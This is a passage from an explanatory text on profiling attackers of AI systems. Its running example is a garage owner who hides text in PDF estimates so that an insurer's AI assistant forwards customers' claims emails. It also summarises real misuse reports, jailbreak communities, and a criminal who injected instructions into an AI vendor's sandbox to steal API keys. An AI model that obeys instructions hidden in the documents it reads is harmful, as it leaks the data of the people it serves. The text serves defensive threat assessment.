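Suppose the insurer's analyst claims that the garage owner would hide text only in estimates for real repairs. Her grounds might be two court cases in which garages inflated genuine bills but invented no accidents. The warrant is that someone who depends on the insurer's business will try to keep it. One rebuttal is that a garage about to close has little to lose. Two cases are not many, so "presumably" is the strongest qualifier she should use. A colleague who disagrees can challenge the cases or the reasoning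 instead of arguing about what garage owners are like.

In a webinos workshop, developers and security specialists used the personas to work out possible attacks. One step in an attack was to trick a user into installing an application, and the Irwin persona prompted them to consider how someone might exploit trust between colleagues. Atzeni and colleagues report that everyone left with a clear idea of the attackers' motives and abilities. The workshop had no comparison group working without personas, so it does not show that personas help people find more real threats.

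Court records also describe only people the authorities caught. Atzeni and colleagues left out hackers working for governments or organised crime because they lacked accurate information about them, though they accepted that such attackers could be very dangerous. This kept guesswork out of the personas but omitted some of the worst threats. *Enhancing the Construction of Attacker Personas in Cybersecurity Software Designs* (Ilesanmi, Faily and colleagues, 2024) also draws on case law, so it too relies on records of people who were caught.

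### Novices who stand in for attackers

Profiles and personas don't show what a person with little expertise could achieve with AI. Researchers can test this by giving honest volunteers some of the tasks an attacker would face. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The first author, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, is not the James Zhang who worked on the taxonomy. The team came from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and UC Berkeley.

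The volunteers worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a science or engineering background did written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between using several AI models and using the internet without AI. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two conditions for longer coding tasks. Volunteers had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Overall, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

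That is strong evidence that AI can supply missing knowledge on a computer, but it does not show that a novice could complete the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a laboratory. AI did not help them complete the main sequence of tasks, although it helped with one part, cell culture. So few novices completed the sequence, with or without AI, that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

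A profile makes it easy to see how the volunteers differ from attackers. Thirteen hours falls in James Zhang's shortest time tier, while the radicalised researcher he describes works for months. Most of those who did the written tasks were paid by the hour with no bonus for success, so they had less reason to persist than someone committed to causing harm. Both trials also used models from 2025, which are well behind the best current ones.

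### Attackers the profiles leave out

Writing down an attacker profile before a test makes it harder to choose one afterwards that suits the result. James Zhang compares this to medical trials, where researchers can register their plans in advance. He proposes that outside auditors check whether a developer's tests match its published profiles, and that a public register record which kinds of attacker the tests cover. The register would expose gaps between the listed profiles and the tests, but not attackers that nobody had thought to list.

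Some of the omitted attackers will be among the most capable. RAND warns that the most capable states probably have methods unknown to security experts, and that publicly known attacks are only a fraction of the total. Others will be ordinary people, such as the chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had tried to get round a refusal out of curiosity. An analyst who profiles only people seeking money or revenge will miss these users.

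Profiles also go out of date as AI replaces skills that attackers used to need. In *SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) agree that sorting threats by type of attacker helps set priorities, but object that it overlooks how AI expands and changes what each type can do. For example, an amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 may be able to buy much more expertise now than in 2024.

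Some attributes in a profile stay accurate longer than others. James Zhang defines domain knowledge as what a person knows without AI, so the garage owner can remain at P2 for years even as AI tools improve. Technical sophistication is less stable because its tiers describe what people can do with AI, and newer products may do that work for them. The garage owner's test assumes that he writes each hidden instruction himself or asks a chatbot for one. If a consumer AI agent can generate and compare hundreds of versions for him, the test is already too easy for the assistant. The insurer should date the profile and repeat the test whenever its assistant or attackers' tools change.

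The analyst can find people missing from the profiles by going back to a record of everyone who has contact with the system, like the one for the shop's chatbot. At the insurer, that record would add claimants, doctors and solicitors, because the assistant also reads their documents.

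## What do recorded attacks show about how attackers behave?

Analysts can check a profile of an attacker against records of real attacks. Investigators write up cases in very different ways, so analysts code the cases with shared frameworks before comparing them.

### Four frameworks for describing an attack

Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain in 2011 to show defenders where they could have stopped an intrusion. The table applies its seven stages to the garage owner's attack on the insurer's AI assistant.

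| Stage | What the attacker does | The garage owner |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | Hears that an AI assistant summarises the estimates |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the harmful file or tool | Hides text in a PDF |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | Uploads it to the repairers' portal |
| Exploitation | Sets off the weakness | The assistant treats his text as a command |
| Installation | Plants software that will stay there | Nothing |
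| Command and control | Directs that software from outside | Nothing |
| Actions on objectives | Takes what he came for | Receives other customers' claims emails |

Two rows are empty because the designers designed the model for malware, and a prompt injection can work without malware. The other rows are still useful. For example, the insurer could remove hidden text at delivery, before the assistant reads it.

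The Diamond Model, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz published in 2013, describes a single event by four features: the adversary, their capability, the infrastructure they used and the victim. An analyst uses the known features to look for the unknown ones. Suppose the insurer's analyst finds one piece of infrastructure, the email address to which the assistant forwarded the claims. If she searches for that address and finds it hidden in an estimate from a second garage, one person may be behind both attacks, or the two garage owners may have bought the same text from someone else.

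MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of what attackers have done in real intrusions. A "tactic" is the attacker's goal at a given step, such as getting passwords, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. Unlike the Kill Chain, ATT&CK does not put the steps in a fixed order. Because each technique has its own code, analysts can count how often attackers use it.

MITRE ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems. It borrows many of ATT&CK's tactics and adds others, such as gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. Its case studies cover both real crimes and exercises in which researchers attacked a system, so the number of cases is weak evidence of how common an attack is.

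One of the real crimes is a fraud against a local tax system in China that checked users' identities by face recognition. In ATLAS's terms, the two people behind it went through these steps:

1. **Resource development.** They bought cheap modified phones, and software that plays a prepared video to an app as if it came from the phone's camera. On an online black market they bought people's personal details and sharp photographs of their faces. Another program turned the photographs into videos in which the faces blinked.
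2. **Access to the model.** They registered accounts in the victims' names, which took them to the face check like any other user.
3. **Evasion.** They played the videos, and the model accepted them.
4. **Impact.** They sent false invoices through the tax system and collected about $77 million.

Neither attacker needed to know how the model worked. They bought nearly everything they used, so a profile that rated only their knowledge of AI would have made them look harmless. The coding doesn't record why they chose the tax system or whether a stricter check would have deterred them. An analyst still needs court records or interviews to learn about motives.

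### Who misuses AI services

The companies that run AI services hold much of the newest evidence about attackers. Anthropic finds cases through its own detection tools and enforcement team, partner organisations, and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Its investigators then work out what the person was doing and, where possible, who they were.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) contains the largest set of coded cases. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selected because they had enough detail to code in ATT&CK. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. These figures count only what people asked Claude to do, so the 6.5% leaves out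 attackers who moved through a network with ordinary hacking tools instead.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. After they removed skill from the score, to avoid comparing it with itself, its correlation with the remaining score was 0.28. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% of the differences in risk (0.28 squared is about 0.08). The number of techniques an attacker used was no better a guide. The attacker with the maximum score used 30, and several low-risk accounts used more. That attacker stood out for having an AI agent link the steps together.

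The score measures how concerning a case is, not whether the attack would work. The choice of accounts could also have weakened the correlation. If Anthropic notices some people because they are obviously skilled and others because the harm is obviously serious, skill and harm will look less connected among these accounts than they are among all attackers. But Guru and colleagues also saw more people of low or moderate skill using Claude in live attacks in the second half of the year.

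Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse. Six of them show the range of people involved.

| Who | Aim | Skill and results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage operation | Ukrainian and European government secrets; drone technology | Custom malware; more than 20 organisations targeted |
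| Chinese-speaking team in Changsha | Espionage; unknown flaws in security products | Two were undergraduates; about 50 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Extortion and the sale of stolen data | Breached companies within hours, but one left his own server's address exposed |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Exposing people linked to a political movement | Worked alone; got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
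| Russian-speaking criminal | Money; access to an unreleased Claude model | Had earlier attacked hotel booking platforms; never reached the model |
| French advertising agency | Political articles for paying clients | At least 8,913 articles, most with little visible audience |

Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it. The hacktivist is the best example, because an analyst who saw only the 14 breached organisations would probably have guessed that a team was responsible. The attackers used familiar methods, including stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on outdated software. People also made certain decisions themselves, such as whom to attack and how to make money from it. The Changsha team scanned foreign governments' networks but carried out its hands-on intrusions only against victims in China, a choice that no description of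 its capacities would have predicted.

In most of these operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, whereas most of the accounts that Guru and colleagues coded used it to prepare. Part of the difference may reflect a real change over time, since the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year they studied to 56.1% in the second. But the most remarkable cases will always look more advanced than a broader sample.

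Google draws on different evidence, including break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigates for clients. In *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, a Hindustan Times article on Google's November 2026 report, chief analyst John Hultquist says attackers still mostly go after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. This agrees with Anthropic's account and strengthens it, because Google's evidence comes partly from victims' networks rather than from a chatbot's logs.

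OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, describes romance scams and several covert influence campaigns. In October, the company banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. People have reason to exaggerate their success to a superior, so investigators need other evidence to establish what the operators achieved. The local staff of the operators' front organisation apparently did not know they were working for Russians and so helped carry out the attack without hostile intent.

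Most people in these reports used AI to harm others. An insurer worried about its own assistant needs to know about the smaller number who attack AI systems, starting with those who write jailbreaks.

### People who write jailbreaks

*Do Anything Now* (2023), by Shen and colleagues, is an early study of jailbreaks shared online. The team collected prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 jailbreaks, which they traced to 131 communities. Only 28 accounts had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, and one effective prompt had stayed online for over 240 days. A few persistent authors can therefore supply many people who only copy and paste. When analysts rate an attacker's skill, they should include the ready-made attacks available to the attacker.

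Interviews can help explain why people write jailbreaks, which posts alone don't. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie et al., 2023) reports 28 in-depth interviews with people who deliberately made language models produce adversarial output. They had a wide range of jobs, and few belonged to a formal testing team, because such teams barely existed. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm that language models could do. Participants worked by hand, learned from one another and often could not say why a trick worked.

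Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious. That fits the people they interviewed, but fraudsters would have been unlikely to volunteer. The finding about curiosity is more reliable because Grosse and Ebert's much larger survey supports it.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) tested people's ability to jailbreak language models rather than their motives. Many of its 92 participants wrote working jailbreaks, whether or not they knew much about the models. The success rates apply to the models of that time, but people's reasons for trying have probably changed less.

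### Prompt injection in real use

Some of the first prompt injections found outside laboratories came from academics. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers, from 14 institutions, with hidden text that told AI systems to review them favourably. One author defended the text as a trap for reviewers who hand their work to AI. These academics resemble the garage owner more than a hacker, because they had a legitimate reason to submit a document, a personal interest in how a machine read it, and an excuse for the hidden text.

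Criminals have since used the method to make money. The Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report injected instructions into an AI vendor's sandbox, an isolated environment where the vendor ran automated evaluations. This gave him the credentials stored there, including keys to several companies' AI models. He then switched to the stolen keys for his own attacks and tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, software that passes requests to different AI models.

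Stolen keys are valuable because the owner pays for whatever the thief does with them. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that, in Mandiant's 2026 investigations, fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a single day and in the worst cases reached $1 million before the victim stopped them.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a wider move from prompts typed into a chat towards indirect injection and tampering with the components that AI systems depend on. These cases suggest two corrections to what the insurer's analyst assumed. The key to which the assistant's usage is billed belongs on her list of assets, because it is worth stealing, as customers' details are. The attacker also may have no particular interest in this insurer, since someone who has found a method that works elsewhere may try it on the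 repairers' portal without knowing or caring what the company does.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

None of these attackers behaved much like the one in a typical research paper on evasion. In such papers, a white-box attacker usually computes the model's gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would alter the output, and uses it to find a tiny change that makes the model wrong.

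In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that the focus on gradient-based attacks had led research away from real threats. They pointed to phishing pages that got past image-based detectors with simple tricks, such as altering a company's logo. A deployed detector is only one part of a larger system, so fooling the model may not be enough, and an attacker will look for the cheapest route. They wanted researchers to describe attackers more precisely and to count what an attack costs. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) recounts that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients.

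The argument is strongest where outsiders can neither inspect the model nor query it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this argument about systems that watch a network for intruders. An attacker normally cannot obtain such a model's gradients or send it test queries, and simple changes made without knowledge of the model are easier.

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) and compared how these practitioners used AI at work with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks. Every attack was possible in some real setting, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would seldom have. This supports the complaint about generous assumptions. The survey covered how companies had set up their systems, so it is evidence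 of what attackers could do rather than what they do.

Incidents since 2025 mostly support Apruzzese and colleagues' claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. Two of the attacks required no gradients. The criminal who attacked AI vendors used written instructions. According to Google's November report, a North Korean group altered a settings file so that starting Claude Code downloaded a backdoor.

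Model extraction is a harder case for them. Researchers had studied it for years, and Google (2026) reported in February that it had seen and stopped frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models. Researchers had anticipated the attack, but an analyst who expected a hacker would have missed a business that wanted to copy a competitor's product. Extraction works through queries, so these attempts aren't evidence that attackers compute gradients.

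The lack of known gradient attacks is weaker evidence than it appears that attackers don't use them. When one succeeds against a malware detector, the file passes as harmless and nobody has a reason to investigate. Some companies also publish models they use themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined one that Gmail uses to identify file types before scanning for malware. The researchers fooled it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. They accept that a real attacker might use trial and error instead of gradients, but assume the attacker's strategy would otherwise be similar.

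The original argument also relied heavily on gradient attacks being hard to carry out, and they have become easier. A criminal who could not have written one in 2022 may now be able to ask a coding assistant for it. The insurer's tests should still start with plain hidden text, because people are known to use it. Testing gradient methods becomes worth the expense if an attacker could get a copy of the assistant's model, or of one similar enough for the same attack to work on both.

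### Attackers missing from the record

Careful attackers are less likely to appear in any of these sources. Suppose 1,000 amateurs and 100 experts misuse an AI service, and the provider detects half of the amateurs but only one expert in twenty. Its records will contain 500 amateurs and five experts, so experts will seem to be about 1% of attackers when they are about 9%. Nobody knows the true detection rates, so an analyst cannot simply correct for them.

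Some attackers are discovered because they make mistakes. NTN24 reports that Google found a tool that discovers and exploits flaws without human help. The tool was on a test server that its owner had left exposed. If the owner had secured the server, they might still be unknown. Other cases are discovered with help from outsiders. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the All Eyes on Wagner project. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake research institute.

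A company that detects an attacker may still see only part of what they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that attackers increasingly seemed to use several companies' models. Anthropic cannot track an influence operation once the content leaves Claude. An attacker with a stolen API key looks like the customer who owns it, and one who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any AI company.

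Companies then choose what to publish, and they have a commercial interest in the choice. Anthropic reports that, apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse involved its most capable models, which have extra safeguards. That may well be true, but it also promotes those models. Google warns about automated attacks and then recommends its own AI for defence. These interests make the published cases a poor basis for estimating how often attacks happen, though they don't make the cases false.

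The record also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Google said it had not seen direct attacks on leading models or generative AI products by the advanced groups it tracks, which often work for states. By November it was describing the North Korean group's misuse of Claude Code. An analyst who had ruled out such groups based on the February statement would have had to add them back to the assessment within nine months. The criminal who attacked thirty AI companies had previously targeted hotel bookings and financial technology, so a list of his past victims would not have included AI companies.

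The insurer's analyst can safely use recorded attacks to add threats to her list and to correct details in a profile. Removing a threat because no one has reported it is much riskier. If she finds no case of a garage owner hiding instructions in an estimate, garage owners may not have tried it, or insurers may never have looked for hidden text.

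## Can psychological profiles and simulated people predict behaviour?

The insurer's analyst now knows what the garage owner could do and how people like him have attacked in the past, but she still can't tell whether he will try. Some researchers use psychology to try to answer this, and others want to build software copies of attackers and watch what they do.

### Motivation, ability and a trigger

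In 2009 the behaviour researcher B. J. Fogg published a model for designers of persuasive technology, meaning products that try to change what people do. In his model, a person acts only if three things coincide: enough motivation, the ability to act, and a trigger that sets the action off. His website, *Fogg Behavior Model*, now uses the word "prompt" instead of "trigger". Kioskli and colleagues, who use the model to profile attackers, describe the likelihood of a behaviour as a product:

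behaviour = motivation × ability × trigger

A product is zero if any factor is zero. The garage owner may have debts and know how to hide text in a PDF, yet do nothing for years until a customer mentions that an AI assistant reads his estimates. The insurer cannot influence his debts, but it can reduce his ability by stripping hidden text from uploads.

The formula doesn't yield a probability until someone decides how to measure the three factors. It also fits any outcome in hindsight, because according to Fogg at least one factor is missing whenever a behaviour does not occur. An analyst who learns that the owner did nothing can always conclude that he lacked a trigger. To predict his behaviour, she would have to measure all three factors beforehand. Until she can, the model is more useful as a checklist for writing misuse cases.

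### Adding personality to the profile

Psychologists often describe personality with the five-factor model, or "Big Five", which gives each person five scores instead of assigning them to a type. The factors are openness to experience, conscientiousness (being efficient and organised), extraversion, agreeableness (tending to trust and comply) and neuroticism (tending to be irritable and unhappy).

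*Estimating Attackers' Profiles Results in More Realistic Vulnerability Severity Scores* (Kioskli and Polemi, 2022) describes an attacker profile that draws on both models and has six groups of four traits.

| Group | Traits |
|---|---|
| Personality | Extraversion; conscientiousness; openness; cognition |
| Social and behavioural | Social exposure; unconventional relationships; not talkative; manipulative |
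| Technical | Penetration testing; forensics; programming; available computing power |
| Motivational | Political; personal; social or cultural; philosophical |
| Trigger | Vulnerable assets; human errors; malfunctions; maintenance problems |
| Soft skills | Attention to detail; not afraid to try; analytical thinking; problem solving |

Motivation and trigger from Fogg's model each have a row, and the technical traits and soft skills roughly cover ability. The personality row takes three of its entries from the Big Five but omits agreeableness and neuroticism. The trigger row is the easiest to fill in and act on because all four triggers are weaknesses on the defender's side.

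An attacker with more than 96% of the traits in each group counts as "sophisticated". The lower types are "experienced" (above 80%), "moderate" (above 21%), "basic" (above 5%) and "insufficient". Kioskli and Polemi use the attacker's type to adjust the severity score of a software flaw.

These bands fit the table badly. If an analyst counts traits, an attacker can have only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of a group of four, so nobody could be "experienced" or "basic". A government hacker with purely political motives would have 25% of the motivational group and could rank no higher than "moderate", however skilled. Grading each trait would avoid the first problem, but the analyst would then have to grade traits such as extraversion in someone she has never met.

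Kioskli and Polemi acknowledge that evidence on attackers' psychology is limited, and the studies they review mostly show weak links. In a survey of 235 IT workers, the correlation with computer crime was 0.37 for disinhibition (poor control of impulses), 0.26 for narcissism and 0.08 for emotional stability. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so disinhibition accounts for about 14% of the variation in computer crime and emotional stability for less than 1%. Among 324 adolescents, psychopathy was related to online aggression, but narcissism was not. That study counted insults and rumours as aggression, as well as hacking Facebook accounts, so it is weak evidence about people who attack companies.

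One would expect weak correlations if a single act depends heavily on the situation. A personality score describes how someone tends to behave across many occasions. The garage owner's score is the same on the day he hides the text as on the hundreds of days he sends an honest estimate.

### Digital clones of attackers

*Optimizing AI System Security* (Kioskli, Ramfos and colleagues, 2024) proposes a plan with four main parts for collecting better data and applying it to AI systems.

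1. **Exercises and interviews.** Potential attackers and defenders take part in "cyber-social exercises", with face-to-face interviews. Researchers use the results to profile them by personality, social behaviour, technical awareness, motivation and triggers.
2. **Digital clones.** Researchers train machine learning models on this data to imitate how attackers make decisions. The clones are meant to reveal an attacker's means, motives and opportunities.
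3. **A chatbot for defenders.** It asks security staff how well they can defend the system and what matters most to the business. Their answers help to update the attacker profiles.
4. **Repeated risk assessment.** Analysts combine the profiles with weaknesses found by explainable AI, a set of techniques for showing why a model produces a given output. They add defences and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable.

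Kioskli and colleagues propose all of this but do not report holding an exercise, training a clone or testing the chatbot. The chatbot would be the easiest part to build. They suggest using fixed rules when it has a set task and a generative model when the conversation is open-ended.

Kioskli also worked on trustSense, an existing questionnaire for teams that work with AI. *Charting Trustworthiness* (Fotis, Kioskli and Seralidou, 2025) describes how it began as a test of individual traits. The researchers showed a draft to 35 partners in a research project, including AI developers, ethicists and people from healthcare, ports and the media. The partners felt that organisations with trained and selected staff might have little need to test individuals, and that a measure of the whole team could be more relevant. The final version therefore asks whether "the team" identifies threats or follows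 policy. The researchers still had to test its reliability. The change is a small warning for the cloning plan, because the people who would use such a tool preferred to ask about working practices instead of personality.

A more basic problem with the clones is finding attackers to copy. Criminals rarely volunteer, so researchers would mostly recruit professionals who attack systems with permission, and a clone trained on them would imitate a professional doing a job rather than a criminal.

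### What decoys did to professional attackers

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment on such professionals. More than 130 red teamers, whose job is to attack clients' networks to test them, spent two days attacking an imitation company network with 50 real machines. Some participants also faced 50 decoys, which looked like real machines in a scan but could not be broken into. The researchers told only some participants that there might be deception on the network. They recorded keystrokes, network traffic and screens, and gave volunteers personality questionnaires, reasoning tests and wristbands that measured heart rate and sweating.

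The red teamers were more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than a large sample of internet users in the US and Canada. They were also less indecisive than a group of students, but did no better on tests of working memory and fluid intelligence. Kioskli and Polemi cite an earlier study in which 72 cybersecurity professionals scored lower on agreeableness than 46 other IT workers. Both results can be true because the comparison groups differ, so describing hackers as disagreeable means little without saying who they are being compared with.

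*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed what 123 of the participants did. EternalBlue, in the last column, is a well-known attack on Windows that worked on several of the real machines.

| Decoys on the network | Told about possible deception | People | Successful exploits reported, average | Detected EternalBlue attempts on real machines, average |
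|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys reduced the number of successes, and decoys combined with a warning hampered people most. This contradicts a common belief that deception works only if the attacker doesn't know about it. People who were warned reached their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't. The researchers think the warned participants were looking for the trick. One participant later admitted wasting a lot of time looking for it.

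People who faced decoys without a warning seem to have reacted differently. They produced nearly three times as many EternalBlue failure messages as any other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In this group, those who suspected deception less tended to report more self-doubt. A plausible explanation is that they blamed themselves or their tools and kept trying.

The experiment gives analysts some reason to think they can predict how groups behave, because changing the situation changed the average behaviour, and the researchers did not need to know any particular attacker's personality. It is less informative about individuals, and the evidence has some weaknesses. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compared the groups on many measures but left out non-significant pairwise results for lack of space, so the published findings probably make the effect look more consistent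 than it was. Participants worked alone for one day on each network, though most were used to working in small teams on jobs lasting a week or two. They also faced no consequences for getting caught.

Whether the results apply to criminals depends on the kind of behaviour. A criminal who scans a network containing 50 decoys receives the same misleading answers as a red teamer and has to spend time sorting them out. There is much less reason to expect criminals to make the same choices about risk, since they may face prison and can leave for an easier target. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues chose red teamers as the closest available group, and say it is unknown how far the findings apply to other attackers.

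### Inferring an attacker's biases

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, has taken the idea further with a programme called ReSCIND (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses). It aims to detect, provoke and exploit attackers' cognitive biases during an attack. Candidates include the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with a failing plan because they have already invested in it, and loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

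*Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) looked for loss aversion in data from a ReSCIND experiment. Professional testers attacked a simulated company network for two days and kept timestamped notes. Seventeen wrote notes good enough to analyse. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o divided the notes into actions and marked those that matched a persistence technique in MITRE ATT&CK. These techniques let an attacker keep access to a computer, for example by changing how it checks passwords. Hans and colleagues reasoned that people who hate losing things would work harder to keep their access.

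The testers used about 14 of these techniques on average. Those who described themselves as less willing to take risks tended to use more, but the correlation (−0.43) narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). In a regression that also included other measures and the testers' level of experience, willingness to take risks was just significant (p = 0.045), but the regression as a whole was not (p = 0.133). The published statistics for the regression also imply 19 people instead of the stated 17.

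Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. A careful professional, loss-averse or not, sets up several ways back into a network because defenders may close one. Disliking risk is also different from loss aversion. The study also tested whether people's choices change when a problem is described in terms of losses. This is closer to loss aversion, but it had almost no relationship with persistence (−0.20, p = 0.41). Researchers could review GPT-4o's reasoning, but Hans and colleagues give no error rate for its labels. They present the work as a proof of concept and call for larger samples.

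*An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* provides further evidence that attackers have biases. People in the experiment generally preferred the more certain option, which is useful for designing decoys for everyone. ReSCIND aims to adapt a defence to one person, so the defender must recognise that person's bias from their actions, without the notes that a study participant might provide.

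*Vision*, a 2026 paper by Alasiri and Hasan, proposes an experiment to infer people's traits from computer logs. Participants would fill in personality questionnaires and then attack a simulated company network that contains traps. One trap is an encrypted file that appears to hold passwords but can't be opened in the time available. The researchers would count how often people retry, how soon they take risks and whether they change strategy after failing. The paper reports no results.

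The file also shows how hard the inference will be. Someone who spends two hours on it may be persistent, or may lack the skill to see that the task is hopeless. The researchers plan to record participants thinking aloud, which could help them tell the two apart, but a company watching a real intruder would have only the two hours of failed attempts to go on.

### Language models that play people

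Language models offer an easier alternative to Kioskli and colleagues' clones. The analyst can skip the exercises, give a model a persona such as Martin, the busy claims handler, or the garage owner, and let it use the insurer's assistant thousands of times.

How closely a simulation must resemble a person depends on its purpose. If a simulated garage owner writes a PDF that makes the assistant forward a customer's email, the insurer has found a real weakness, because the PDF would work whoever wrote it. But if the analyst wants to know how often handlers skip the original estimate, or whether the owner would give up after five failures, the simulation is useful only if it behaves as the real people would.

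Language models are fairly good at analysing what people write. Hans and colleagues cite research in which models inferred Big Five traits from social media posts about as accurately as established methods, and classified texts about as reliably as human coders. Neither task requires the model to simulate the person's behaviour, let alone the effects of fatigue or frustration over two days.

Data from real people suggest checking simulated attackers for variety and obedience. The testers in the loss-aversion study used between 6 and 27 persistence techniques. A simulation in which every attacker used 13 or 14 would match the average but miss both extremes. In the Tularosa study, red teamers differed widely in how well they followed the instructions for recording their progress. Developers train language models to be helpful and compliant, so a simulated Martin may follow the security policy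 more faithfully than the real one. A model may also refuse to act as a criminal, or play one who is too polite and gives up too readily.

Too little variety can distort a risk estimate even when the average is correct. Suppose half of the claims handlers open the original for 10% of estimates and the other half for 70%, an average of 40%. The simulated handlers all open it for 40%. The garage owner's fraud works only if the same handler skips the original three times in a row. Among the real handlers, the chance is:

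½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.38

In the simulation, the chance of success is 0.6³, or about 0.22. The analyst would underestimate the true chance by more than 40%, because nearly all of the danger comes from the careless half.

She can find this error by setting aside some real logs, asking the simulated staff to do the same work, and comparing the full range of behaviour in both sets of logs, not just the averages. She can't do this for the garage owner because she has no logs of real garage owners attacking. Simulating him can give her ideas for misuse cases, but the number of simulated owners who choose to attack is not evidence of how many real ones will.

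### False alarms and stigma

Suppose someone did develop a good profile. Like the personality test for employees, it would mostly flag innocent people, because attackers are so rare. To see how accurate it would have to be, imagine the insurer using it to screen the 5,000 garages, doctors, solicitors and claimants who send it documents each year. Assume that five of them will hide instructions for the assistant, and that the profile correctly flags 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The share of flagged people who are really attackers is:

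(p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of attackers (0.001), s is the share of them that the profile catches (0.8), and f is the share of innocent people it flags (0.05). The insurer would flag four of the five attackers and 250 innocent people, so about 1.6% of the people flagged would be attackers. For half of them to be attackers, the profile could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of innocent people, or four in 5,000. Nothing in the research on attackers' traits comes near that accuracy.

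What happens to a flagged person matters as much as the number of errors. If a flag only means that software scans the document a second time, 250 false alarms do almost no harm. If the insurer stops working with those garages, it seriously harms many people who did nothing wrong. Kioskli and Polemi suggest that employers might test job applicants for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, but urge caution on ethical, practical and privacy grounds. They also expect applicants would not answer honestly.

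Some of the supposed warning signs are medical or social problems. A list of risk factors that Kioskli and Polemi take from the US cybersecurity agency CISA includes alcoholism, self-injury and poor social skills, alongside convictions and a history of breaking rules. They say no study has validated the list. An employee who knows that the security team has such a list may hide a drinking problem instead of getting help. In terrorism research, CREST's *Science of violent extremism risk assessment and management* criticises the search for a single decisive cause, such as mental illness or time in prison. It credits some studies with great progress in measuring how common risk factors are in the general population, and calls for finer comparisons between countries and between groups within the population. Analysts need such figures to tell whether a trait is more common among attackers than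 among everyone else.

Instead of judging people's characters, the insurer would do better to add a fake customer record, with an email address that belongs to no one, to the documents that the assistant searches. Nobody has an honest reason to write to that address, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues note that decoys produce few false alarms for the same reason. If the decoy exposed only three of the five attackers and wrongly implicated one innocent person, three out of four flags would be correct. It would also expose attackers with unremarkable personalities, but only after they had started to attack.

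## How are people's choices turned into probabilities?

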